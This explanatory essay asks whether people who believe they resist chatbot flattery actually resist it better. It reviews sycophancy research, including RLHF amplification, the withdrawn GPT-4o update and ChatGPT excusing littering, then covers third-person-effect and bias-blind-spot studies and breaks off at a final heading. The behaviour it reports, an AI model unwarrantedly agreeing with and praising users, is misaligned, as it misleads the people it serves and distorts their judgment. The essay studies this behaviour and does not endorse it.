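# Do People Who Think They Resist AI Flattery Resist It Better?

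## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Many people believe that flattery does not work on them. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Caesar believes this too. Decius Brutus, one of the men plotting to kill him, explains to the others how to exploit this belief. When Decius tells Caesar that Caesar hates flatterers, Caesar agrees, "being then most flattered". On the day of the murder, Caesar plans to stay at home, but Decius talks him out of it.

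Chatbots raise the same question. They often agree with their users, or praise them, more than the facts justify, and some users say they aren't fooled. Are those users swayed less than people who make no such claim? Are experts swayed less, or people who are good at judging when they might be wrong? If so, developers could aim their warnings at everyone else. If not, confidence doesn't show who needs protection, and people who dismiss a warning may need it as much as anyone.

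Noticing flattery is different from resisting it. A user quoted in the headline of Caddy (2026), *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, says, "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits." This user notices the flattery and enjoys it anyway, but we can't tell from the remark whether it also changes what the user believes.

### What sycophancy is and where it comes from

In AI research, sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user when this is not warranted. Agreeing with a correct claim is therefore not sycophancy. The term does not imply that the system wants something, as a human flatterer does. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, trace sycophancy in chatbots to training data, training objectives and design choices.

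One reply can contain two forms of flattery, agreement and praise. Fortune (2026) described someone who had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park without bins and asked ChatGPT whether that was all right. ChatGPT sided with the user by blaming the park, and praised the user as "commendable" for having looked for a bin. People on the Reddit forum where the question came from thought the litterer should have taken the rubbish home.

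Agreement and praise need separate treatment because a chatbot can do one without the other. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person. In one experiment they reviewed, researchers increased or decreased agreement and praise independently inside a model. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, and only 12 with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Open persuasion is different from agreement because the chatbot argues for a view the user does not yet hold, whereas agreement pushes the user further in the direction they already lean. A stubborn person might therefore resist persuasion but still be easily swayed by agreement.

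Sycophancy in chatbots comes largely from how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks by giving each answer a score, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the people comparing answers slightly prefer those that take the user's side, the scores will reflect that preference and the training will strengthen it.

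Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. When a user's question states a false belief, light training makes the chatbot agree more if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and less if they score lower. The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model draw several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. As it drew more answers, it agreed more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others.

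The pressure is real but uneven, and the human preferences behind it look weaker than usually described. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded three large collections of human choices between answers. In the collection with the strongest lean toward agreement, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. In the collection with the weakest lean, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the lean was also in cases where agreement was appropriate. They also found pressure from another source, a short profile of the user placed directly before the question, which raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

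In the best-known failure, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI went with the users. People showed a similar preference in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), where 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

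### Resistance is a comparison

Resistance here means how close a person's belief, choice or self-judgment stays to what it would have been without a message. It is not good in itself, since someone who ignores a sound correction is also resisting.

Suppose a student shows an essay to a chatbot, the chatbot calls it brilliant, and the student then rates it 80 out of 100. If the student would have given it 80 anyway, the student fully resisted the flattery. If the student would have given it 60, the chatbot added 20 points. Nobody can tell which happened, because nobody can observe how the same student would have rated the essay without the conversation. Asking for a rating beforehand helps only somewhat, since people change their minds on a second look even without flattery.

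Experiments get around this by estimating an average effect instead of the effect on each individual. Researchers randomly assign people to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, so the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, and the difference between the group averages estimates the average effect. The result depends on which chatbot is used for comparison. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with a neutral one. Someone who saw only the first comparison might attribute to flattery a difference that the challenging chatbot had caused.

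### Wrong on average, right in order

Self-rated resistance is a person's own statement of how hard they are to influence. It can be wrong in two ways, which people easily confuse. Suppose five people each predict how many points a flattering chatbot would add to their rating of their own essay. A low prediction is a claim of high resistance. Suppose also that we know the true figures, though in reality this is impossible.

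| Person | True shift | Prediction, order right | Prediction, order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Ben | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Chloe | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Dev | 25 | 8 | 10 |
| Eva | 30 | 10 | 4 |

When the predictions are in the right order, all five people still overrate their resistance. They expect to shift by 6 points on average but actually shift by 20. This gap is the average illusion. The predictions still rank people correctly, from Ana, who is the most resistant, to Eva, who is the least. A developer who could afford to warn only two people could correctly pick Dev and Eva from the predictions alone.

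The shuffled column contains the same five predictions, so the average illusion is as large as before, but the correlation between prediction and true shift is now zero. The developer would warn Dev and Ana, even though Ana needs the warning least. The shuffle has removed ranking validity, which holds when people who rate themselves as more resistant than others actually shift less.

Two well-known findings in psychology are the third-person effect, the tendency to judge that messages influence other people more than oneself, and the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. A population can show both tendencies on average even if its members know quite well how they compare with one another, so neither finding can establish whether people who rate their resistance to AI flattery higher actually resist it better.

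### The number that answers it

A regression can. It needs an experiment in which people rate their own resistance before they meet the chatbot, and it has the form

Y = a + bT + cS + dTS

Let Y be a person's rating of their own essay after the conversation, from 0 to 100. T is 1 if the person got the flattering chatbot and 0 if they got the neutral one. S is the person's self-rated resistance to flattery. In the simplest version, S is 0 for people who call themselves easy to flatter and 1 for people who call themselves hard to flatter.

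The coefficient a is the average rating among "easy" people who had the neutral chatbot, and b is what flattery adds to their ratings. The coefficient c is the gap between "hard" and "easy" people when neither group is flattered. Flattery adds b + d for the "hard" people, so d is the difference that self-rated resistance makes to the effect of flattery. If flattery raises ratings, a negative d means that people who claim resistance do resist flattery better. A d of zero means that their claim does not predict who shifts, and a positive d means that they shift more than the rest. Statisticians call this dependence of a treatment's effect on a trait moderation, and they call the product TS the interaction term.

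Many studies instead "control for" a trait, meaning they include cS but leave out dTS. This does not test moderation, as two invented sets of averages show.

| | Neutral chatbot | Flattering chatbot | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effects: "easy" people | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Equal effects: "hard" people | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| Unequal effects: "easy" people | 60 | 74 | 14 |
| Unequal effects: "hard" people | 60 | 66 | 6 |

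Where the effects are equal, the trait makes a large difference to the ratings (c is 15) but none to the influence of flattery (d is 0). Where they are unequal, c is 0 and d is −8, so people who call themselves hard to flatter do shift less. If the two groups are the same size, a regression that only controls for S gives the same average effect of 10 points in both cases. A researcher could truthfully write that the effect held after controlling for self-rated resistance, without learning whether it differed between the two groups.

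Even a real d needs careful interpretation. People who already rate their essays at 95 can gain only five more points, so a group that starts high can look resistant because it has little room to rise. And since nobody assigns self-belief at random, d can show who shifts less, which is enough for deciding whom to warn, but not that the belief protects them.

### Why most studies are too small

Suppose 400 people take part, with equal numbers in all four combinations of chatbot and self-rating, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) shows how to calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the average effect it is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation and N the number of people, or 2 points here. The interaction is a difference between two differences,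 each estimated from half the people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, or 4 points. With the unequal effects in the table, the study would almost certainly detect the average effect of 10, which is five standard errors from zero, but would miss the interaction of −8 about half the time because it is only two standard errors from zero.

Assuming an interaction of that size is also optimistic. Gelman's default guess is an interaction half as large as the average effect, as when flattery adds 12.5 points in one group and 7.5 in the other. The interaction's standard error is also twice as large, so the study must be four times as precise to detect it equally reliably. Because standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, this takes 4², or 16, times as many people. For an 80% chance of detection, the average effect takes about 125 people and the interaction about 2,000. A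 study with only 125 people has a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and when it does, its estimate will be more than three times too large on average.

The multiple of 16 is a default, and it would be smaller if self-ratings predicted resistance very well. If flattery added 20 points for "easy" people and nothing for "hard" ones, detecting the interaction would take no more people than detecting the average effect. A smaller difference between the groups would take more. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, showing that a trait cuts an effect by 70% takes 800 people if the original study had 100. Noisy questionnaires raise the number further. If only 60% of the variation in self-rated resistance reflects real differences between people, the required sample grows by about two thirds.

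The test should compare flattery's effect between the groups, because testing each group separately can mislead. Suppose flattery adds 10 points for "easy" people and 6 for "hard" ones, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first effect is statistically significant, so it looks as though only the "easy" people fell for it. But the difference between the groups is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, and a difference that size often arises by chance. Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many interaction studies seem to have worked. Concluding that self-ratings are useless because a small study found no significant interaction is also a mistake, and at least as common a risk here.

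Later studies often report effects in standard deviations, so that results on different scales can be compared. A standardised effect size is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation. In the example, a difference of 10 points would be an effect size of 0.5, and 0.2 usually counts as small. The effect size is usually written d or g, and this d is unrelated to the coefficient in the regression.

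### Who might resist, and how anyone would know

Besides self-rating, S can be expertise, which includes both knowledge of the subject and persuasion knowledge (what a person knows about persuaders' motives and tactics, and uses to cope with them). S can also be metacognitive skill, the ability to tell when one is wrong. Researchers measure this skill either as metacognitive sensitivity (how well confidence separates a person's right answers from the wrong ones) or as calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right). Some studies use need for cognition, a self-reported liking for effortful thinking, which is closer to a self-rating than to a skill because people can like thinking hard without being good at it.

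Studies measure the outcome Y, influence, in different ways. Some ask people how much they felt a message affected them. Others ask an outsider to judge, as Decius judged Caesar. Only an experiment with a comparison group measures how much the message changed people. Felt influence is a poor test of self-knowledge because people who say beforehand that they are hard to flatter are likely to say afterwards that the flattery did nothing, so their two answers will match whether or not either is true. They may not even have noticed the flattery. In the experiment discussed in *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, participants trusted sycophantic answers more than balanced ones but thought the two equally neutral.

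## The third-person effect: people say others are swayed more than they are

Media researchers have long studied the belief that other people are easier to sway than oneself. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it the third-person effect in 1983, though his interest began with a story he had come across more than thirty years earlier. During the Second World War, Japanese leaflets told Black American soldiers on Iwo Jima that Japan had no quarrel with them and that they should surrender or desert. Davison found no sign that the leaflets had worked, but commanders withdrew the unit the next day, apparently because they feared the leaflets might sway the soldiers.

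Some years later, Davison asked West German journalists how much newspaper editorials influenced readers. They commonly answered that editorials had "little effect on people like you and me" but a considerable effect on ordinary readers. They had no evidence for this. Davison then ran four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each. New Yorkers thought a campaign theme in the governor's race had swayed other voters more than it had swayed them, and people thought television advertising had influenced other children more than it had influenced them as children.

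Davison predicted that people would see this difference and act on it, as the officers did. He also wrote that people "overestimate" the effect on others. His surveys couldn't show that, because they recorded only what people believed about influence, and nobody had measured the influence itself. Much of the later research has the same limitation.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually show people a message and ask how much it influences them and how much it influences others, often on a scale from 1 to 7. They then subtract:

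perceived gap = estimated effect on others − estimated effect on self

A third-person effect is a positive gap between how much people say a message sways others and how much they say it sways them, which is not the same as self-rated resistance. Someone who answers 6 for others and 5 for themselves has a gap of 1, and so does someone who answers 2 and 1, although the first person expects to be swayed a lot and the second hardly at all. Schmierbach, Andsager and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Another Point of View*, a set of essays on 40 years of this research, that when the gap predicts something else, such as support for censorship, the prediction may come entirely from one of the two answers.

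In *Why I am less persuaded than you* (Douglas, Sutton and Stathi, 2010), the gap appeared even without side-by-side questions, which might invite people to compare themselves with others. The study showed 132 British students six advertisements that relied on celebrities and attractive models and gave no arguments. Each student rated the advertisements' influence on either themselves or other students, never both. The average rating was 1.53 out of 7 for themselves and 3.03 for other students.

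The students also believed that some kinds of people resist advertising better than others. In a pilot study, the traits they most often gave to people who fall for advertising included weak-mindedness and being uncritical. In the main study, students expected advertisements to have less influence on someone the more they thought that person enjoyed effortful thinking, and they believed that they themselves enjoyed it more than others did. Statistically, this belief helped to account for the gap. But Douglas and colleagues measured only perceptions, so we don't know whether the students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were any harder to persuade.

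### A large gap that can reverse

Paul, Salwen and Dupagne pooled 32 studies in 2000 and found an average third-person effect of r = 0.50, or roughly 1.15 standard deviations. The gap was larger among students and in non-random samples, so the average probably overstates the gap in the general public. A meta-analysis by Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), *Understanding the third-person perception*, covered 106 studies and found that differences in research procedure did not affect the result.

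The gap did depend on whether people would be proud or ashamed to have followed the message. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024) give the figures from the 2008 analysis in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*. The gap was 0.86 standard deviations for undesirable messages, such as those promoting something harmful, and 0.65 for ambiguous ones. For desirable messages it was −0.17, meaning people reported slightly more influence on themselves than on others, but this figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

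Researchers call a negative gap a first-person effect. Moser and colleagues suspected that the effect was real but that some odd cases had hidden it. For instance, a person who dislikes rap may say that a rap song against violence has little influence on them, even if they agree with its message. Moser and colleagues therefore reanalysed only the studies of advertising, which is plainly meant to persuade. The gap was 0.83 for undesirable advertisements and −0.47 for desirable ones. It was −0.16 in a second set of studies about public service announcements.

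The reversal depends partly on the researchers' choices. The −0.47 figure comes from only seven effects, and the −0.16 figure appeared after they excluded some studies from a meta-analysis whose original average was −0.09. Still, the contrast with undesirable messages is large in every version. People's estimates of how much they are influenced depend heavily on how admitting it would look, so self-rated resistance is hard to take at face value. Hardly anyone is proud of falling for flattery, so almost anyone would probably say it has little influence on them. People might more readily admit that a chatbot's agreement had influenced them if they took the agreement for good advice.

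### Who is wrong?

Suppose every student in a class reads the same text and estimates its effect on themselves and on their classmates. Averaged over the whole class, the two real effects are equal. If the average estimates differ, the students are wrong about themselves, their classmates or both.

Early studies disagreed about whether people judge a message's effect more accurately for themselves or for others. In 1991, Gunther had people read a negative newspaper article about a police chief and compared their opinions of him with those of people who had not read it. Readers' estimates of the article's effect on themselves were closer to this difference than their estimates for others. Cohen and colleagues had used a similar method in 1988 and found the reverse. Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, noticed that both studies had compared answers on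 two different scales. A reader who answers "+2" when asked how much an article changed their opinion may not have moved two points on the scale that measures the opinion.

Douglas and Sutton asked people only for their attitudes and calculated the changes themselves. In their first experiment, 65 psychology students in New Zealand rated six statements about gun control from 1 to 7. A week later, the students read a text from a pro-gun website and rated the statements again, once for their current views and once for the views they remembered holding before reading it. They also estimated their classmates' views at both times. The students had moved 0.45 points toward the pro-gun side, but only 0.07 points from where they remembered starting. By their estimates, their classmates had moved 0.33 points.

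This experiment had no control group, so something other than the text could have changed the students' minds during the week. In the next two experiments, Douglas and Sutton randomly assigned people to read a text or not, and used the average attitude of those who didn't as the starting point. The text argued that fossil fuels were harmless in one experiment (87 students) and harmful in the other (92 friends and relatives of students). In *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories* (2008), Douglas and Sutton used the same design with 96 British students and a sheet of claims that Princess Diana's death was no accident.

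| Text | Real change | Change people saw in themselves | Change people saw in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Fossil fuels are harmless | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Fossil fuels are harmful | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Diana's death was no accident | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

In every row, people noticed only part of their own change, and their estimates for others were closer to the truth. But the evidence is stronger in some rows than in others, as a little algebra shows. The change that people missed is their real change minus the change they saw in themselves:

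(now − before) − (now − remembered) = remembered − before

The amount by which people underestimate their own change equals the distance their memory of the old view has shifted toward the new one, because the current attitude cancels out. If the underestimate is real, their remembered attitudes must differ from the true starting point. They clearly did in the gun and Diana experiments. In the two fossil-fuel experiments, the remembered attitudes did not differ significantly from the control group's attitudes, although Douglas and Sutton report the underestimate itself as significant. The comparison with the control group is the safer test because it allows for chance variation in both groups.

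The other half of their conclusion, that people are right about how much others change, is also less secure than it sounds. It rests on finding no significant difference between the real change and the change people saw in others, in groups of only 42 to 65 readers. The students also misjudged where their classmates had started. Before anyone had read the pro-gun text, they put the class average at 3.75 on the gun scale, but it was 2.67.

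In *Another Point of View*, Meirick describes a study of election polls that found both mistakes. The poll results moved some people toward the leading candidate and some away. People in both groups thought that others had moved in the same direction but further, when in fact the others had moved less. Together, these studies make it likely that people underestimate how far a message has moved them. Whether they also overestimate its effect on others seems to vary with the message and the method.

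These findings concern how people misjudge their own change on average. Douglas and Sutton do not report whether the students who saw the least change in themselves had really changed the least. They could have checked this only in the gun experiment, where they measured the same people before and after. Even then, the result would have been hard to trust, because each student's current rating is used to calculate both the real and the perceived change. A careless tick on that one questionnaire would raise or lower both together and make the student look more self-aware than they were.

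Douglas and Sutton did compare two measures of each person's perceived gap, one calculated from the attitude ratings and one from the usual direct questions about influence. If both measured the same belief, they should have ranked people similarly. The correlation was −0.06 in the first experiment, 0.40 in the second and 0.05 in the third. Douglas and Sutton trust the second experiment most, because its questions were clearer than those in the first and its comparison group was better defined than the one in the third. But when two measures of the gap are unrelated, they can't both be good indicators of who is resistant.

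### When people are right to think others are easier to sway

A particular person may be justified in thinking that a message sways others more, because some people see less of it than others do or know more about its subject. McLeod, Detenber and Eveland, in *Behind the third-person effect*, found that people judge the effect on others by a simple rule, that more exposure means more influence, but see the effect on themselves as more complicated and dependent on conditions. The simple rule can be reasonable, since a person who rarely uses chatbots may have good reason to think that chatbot flattery has more effect on people who use them all day.

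This can't explain the gap in Douglas and Sutton's experiments, where people had all read the same text and were comparing themselves with people like themselves. But it could explain why particular individuals report a gap. Lyons (2022) tested that in *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, using three nationally representative surveys with a total of 10,004 Americans. He compared how susceptible to false news people thought they were with behavioural measures of their actual susceptibility. Of those who thought others were more susceptible than themselves, 62 to 68% were less susceptible than average.

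This is closer to a test of ranking validity than anything in Douglas and Sutton's work, and it gives some support to people who think they are hard to fool. How much support depends on how many people are less susceptible than average, which need not be half. Suppose eight people in a group of ten each believe one false story, and the other two believe six each. The average is two stories, so 80% of the group is less susceptible than average. If all ten claimed to be harder to fool than average, 80% would be right, even though their claims would not help identify which people were less susceptible. Since the third-person effect is so common, some of Lyons's 62 to 68% may have arisen in the same way.

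Lyons also found that the kinds of involvement in a subject that are linked to a larger gap tend not to be linked to real overconfidence. This fits the idea that the gap is partly justified. But being good at spotting false news may not help much against praise, which often contains no fact to check.

A newer result suggests the opposite. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. People were more likely to be right about a particular headline when they were confident about it. People who were confident in their abilities in general did worse, but this pattern was less consistent when the researchers repeated the study with 498 people. Saying "I'm hard to flatter" is much more like general confidence than like confidence about a single headline.

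### Bots, ChatGPT and AI-generated misinformation

Research on the third-person effect has reached AI, but most of it measures only what people believe about influence. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed 964 people 20 Twitter profiles, half of them social bots (automated accounts that pose as real people). They asked which were which, without telling people whether they were right. Before the task, people rated the influence of bots on others at 3.1 out of 5 and on themselves at 2.0. Afterwards, the ratings rose to 3.5 and 2.3, and the gap between them widened slightly. Without a control group, Yan and colleagues could not rule out that the ratings changed simply because people answered the same questions twice.

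They measured how well people recognised bots, a skill people might rely on to resist them, but not whether the bots influenced anyone. Before the task, people rated their ability to recognise bots on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra point was associated with about one percentage point more accuracy, so someone who gave themselves the top rating would correctly identify only about one more profile in 20 than someone who gave themselves the lowest. After the task, people's confidence no longer predicted their accuracy, and those whose confidence had risen the most tended to have done worse. Self-rated skill therefore predicted accuracy too weakly to be useful for deciding whom to warn. Recognising a bot from its profile is also a different task from resisting a chatbot that is openly presented as one.

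In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. People expected to benefit more than others from its positive influence, which is a first-person effect. They also thought they were better than others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently. This perceived gap in ability was related to how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not to how much they actually knew. People who perceived a larger gap were less supportive of government regulation and more supportive of teaching people about AI.

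The survey didn't measure ChatGPT's actual influence, so it can't show whether people who feel knowledgeable resist it better. It does give a reason to be careful with the word "expert". If people think they are better than others at using ChatGPT because they feel they know more, then someone who resists flattery because of real expertise and someone who only feels like an expert may describe themselves the same way.

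Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, found a larger gap among people with higher AI literacy when the message was AI-generated health misinformation. Short lessons made people better at detecting misinformation but also made the gap smaller. This suggests that the gap doesn't simply reflect skilled people correctly seeing themselves as skilled, because then the lessons should have widened it. The study was a single experiment, and it measured whether people detected the misinformation, not whether it changed their beliefs.

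Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people saw themselves, not only others, as easily influenced. People may have become more realistic about what AI can do, or they may find it less embarrassing to admit that a convincing AI-made fake could fool them than that an advertisement could. Fu and Li measured only perceptions, so their results fit either explanation.

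## The bias blind spot: people see bias in others and miss it in themselves

Someone who says that flattery doesn't work on them is claiming that compliments play no part in how they judge their own essay or conduct. People make similar claims about many other influences on their judgment. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot* and studied it in surveys and experiments.

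In the first survey, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, including the halo effect, which leads people to think that someone attractive is also nicer or more able. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and the average American's at 6.8. Stanford students may have grounds to think they reason better than the average American, so the next year's class compared themselves with classmates instead. They still rated themselves as less susceptible, but the gap shrank from 1.4 points to 0.8.

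The second class made no such claim about procrastination, nerves before public speaking or underestimating how long a job will take. If anything, they rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates. Pronin and colleagues suggested that people admit to these failings because they notice them, even if only afterwards. Consistent with this idea, 76 travellers surveyed at San Francisco airport thought they were less prone than other travellers to biases that people seldom notice in themselves, but equally prone to biases that people do notice. However, the seldom-noticed biases were mostly also the more embarrassing ones, so the survey could not show whether the travellers failed to see these biases in themselves or did not want to admit them. Being swayed by flattery is probably both hard to notice and embarrassing.

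### Denying a bias just after showing it

The surveys recorded only what people believed about themselves. In their next study, Pronin and colleagues also tested for the bias itself. They had 91 students compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and said how they would score on the most accurate and objective measures available. Only 19 of the 79 said they would score less favourably than they had rated themselves. Most of the others said their ratings were accurate, and some said they had been too modest.

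Some of these 60 students may have been right. Pronin and colleagues assumed that about half of the whole group, or 46 students, could really be better than average. Even if all 46 were among the 60, at least 14 students had shown the bias, read a description of it and then denied it. The true number is probably higher, because someone can be better than average and still overrate themselves. But the study gives no way to tell which of the 60 had shown the bias.

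The last study came closer to flattery. Researchers gave twenty pairs of strangers a test of "social intelligence" and made up the scores. They told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had done better than most Stanford students, and the other that they had done worse. In 15 of the pairs, the person with the good score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. The people in these pairs then read about people's tendency to trust tests they do well on, and rated how much the scores had influenced their own opinion of the test and their partner's. They rated the influence 3.6 out of 7 for themselves and 4.3 for their partner.

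Nearly all of this gap came from the people with good scores, who rated the influence on themselves at 3.7 and on their partners at 5.0. People with bad scores saw about as much influence on themselves as on their partners. So the people who had received an undeserved compliment thought the other person's judgment had suffered more. They may have been partly right, because the people with bad scores rejected the test more firmly than the people with good scores endorsed it. Since everyone received either a good or a bad score, the study can't show how much the compliment alone changed anyone's opinion.

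### Why influence can feel like nothing

Psychologists explain the blind spot partly by the introspection illusion, the mistake of trusting what you find by looking inward even when that can't reveal the answer. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a man called Rodger. Suppose that you and Joan both find Rodger attractive and think he speaks well.

To check whether a speaker's looks influenced your opinion of his speech, you search your memory for a moment when they did. You remember what he said, but no thought like "he's handsome, so this must be a good speech". The halo effect can occur without such a thought, so you would find nothing whether or not it had influenced you. You still take finding nothing as evidence that your judgment was fair.

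You can't search Joan's memory, so you go by her behaviour and by what you know about people in general. She is attracted to Rodger, she praises his speech, and people often overrate those they find attractive. You conclude that she is probably biased, although the same evidence applies to you. Pronin (2007) adds a second source of the blind spot, which is that people believe they see the world as it is. They therefore tend to think that anyone who disagrees with them must be biased.

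A user flattered by a chatbot is in the same position. If the chatbot calls their business plan excellent, they can look inward and find reasons to like the plan, some of which the chatbot may have supplied, but they are unlikely to find the thought "I believe this because it flattered me". Comparing their present opinion with their earlier one may not help either, because in some of Douglas and Sutton's experiments people misremembered their old opinions as closer to their new ones.

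People who deny being influenced by flattery are more likely to have been influenced only if those it sways deny it more often than the rest. Suppose flattery sways 60 out of 100 users, and 90% of those users and 90% of the others say that it had no effect on them. Of the 90 users who deny being influenced, 54 were swayed. That is 60%, the same share as among all users, so in this case knowing that someone denies it doesn't help us predict whether they were swayed.

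### Are people who deny bias more biased?

In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich tested whether people with more cognitive ability, or with more thoughtful habits of mind, have a smaller bias blind spot. People who scored higher on their measures, which included need for cognition and open-minded thinking, tended to have larger blind spots.

They also tested whether people showed several biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. People with smaller blind spots were no less biased. Even the blind spot for one particular bias generally did not predict how strongly a person showed that bias. The self-ratings therefore failed a test of ranking validity, though for errors of reasoning and not for flattery, because they did not predict bias in either direction.

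*The New Yorker* reported the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the article claimed intelligent people are more susceptible to biases, whereas West and colleagues had written that most biases are less common among people with more cognitive ability. So an intelligent person who claims to be less biased than average may sometimes be right.

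Scopelliti and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure the size of each person's blind spot. People read about 14 biases and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average American show each one. The score is the average American's rating minus their own, averaged over the 14 biases. Like the third-person gap, it depends partly on how people see others. Among 661 Americans recruited online, the average score was about 1.5, and only one person rated themselves as clearly more biased than the average American. The scores were also stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between the first and second scores of 83 people who answered again eight days later.

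Scopelliti and colleagues then compared the scores with other measures. A positive correlation means people who scored higher on the other measure claimed to be less biased relative to others.

| Measure | People | Correlation with blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 260 | 0.16 |
| Self-reported SAT score, maths | 248 | −0.13 |
| Self-reported SAT score, verbal | 248 | 0.10 (not significant) |
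| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 101 | −0.23 |
| Six tests of decision-making | 100 | 0.02 to 0.14 (none significant) |

People who said they liked effortful thinking had slightly larger blind spots, as West and colleagues had found, although people who did well on the puzzles, which require effortful thinking, had slightly smaller ones. The puzzle result is the study's best evidence that people who claim to be less biased reason worse, and it is weak, because a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people. Scores on the decision-making tests had no clear link to the size of the blind spot, but with 100 people Scopelliti and colleagues could easily have missed a correlation weaker than 0.2.

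### Ignoring advice and learning from a lesson

In another experiment, Scopelliti and colleagues measured how far people moved when someone else disagreed with them. They asked 178 people to estimate the weight of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each estimate, people saw a guess that they believed came from another participant, and could then revise their own. The weight a person gave to this advice was

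(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

People with large blind spots (one standard deviation above average) moved their estimates 16% of the way toward the advice, and people with small ones (one standard deviation below) moved theirs 22%. By the definition used here, people who thought they were less biased than others resisted slightly more. The advice they resisted was probably useful, since other research has found that taking advice usually improves estimates. Resistance to a stranger's different guess is also weak evidence of resistance to a chatbot that agrees with you.

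Scopelliti and colleagues also tested whether people with large blind spots learn less from a lesson about bias. They randomly assigned 297 people to read either a short text about the fundamental attribution error or an unrelated text. People make this error when they attribute someone's behaviour to character even though the situation explains it, such as thinking that someone frightened before a bungee jump must be an anxious person. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to bring out the error. The lesson reduced errors on average, but it helped people with large blind spots less. Scopelliti and colleagues concluded that believing one is less biased than others may make bias harder to reduce.

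Their regression supports a different explanation. Among people who had not read the lesson, each extra point on the blind-spot scale went with about 14% fewer errors. People who claimed to be less biased than others were therefore right, at least about this bias, and had fewer errors for the lesson to correct. Among people who had read it, the size of the blind spot made almost no difference. The lesson seems to have reduced errors among people with small blind spots to the same level as everyone else's, and nothing suggests that those who had thought themselves less biased ended up worse.

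The difference in how much the lesson helped is also less certain than it looks. Scopelliti and colleagues used a statistical model that requires the variance of the error counts to be about equal to their mean, but the variance was nearly twice the mean (7.5 against 4.2). This makes the reported p-values too small. After a rough correction, the link between large blind spots and fewer errors remains significant, but the difference in the lesson's effect does not.

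The evidence therefore provides little support for the claim that people who deny being biased are more biased than others. The puzzle results support it slightly, the tests by West and colleagues show no link, and the results for untrained readers in the last experiment suggest the opposite. Nearly everyone denies being biased, so a person's denial is poor evidence that they are either unbiased or more biased than others.

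### Moved by AI without noticing

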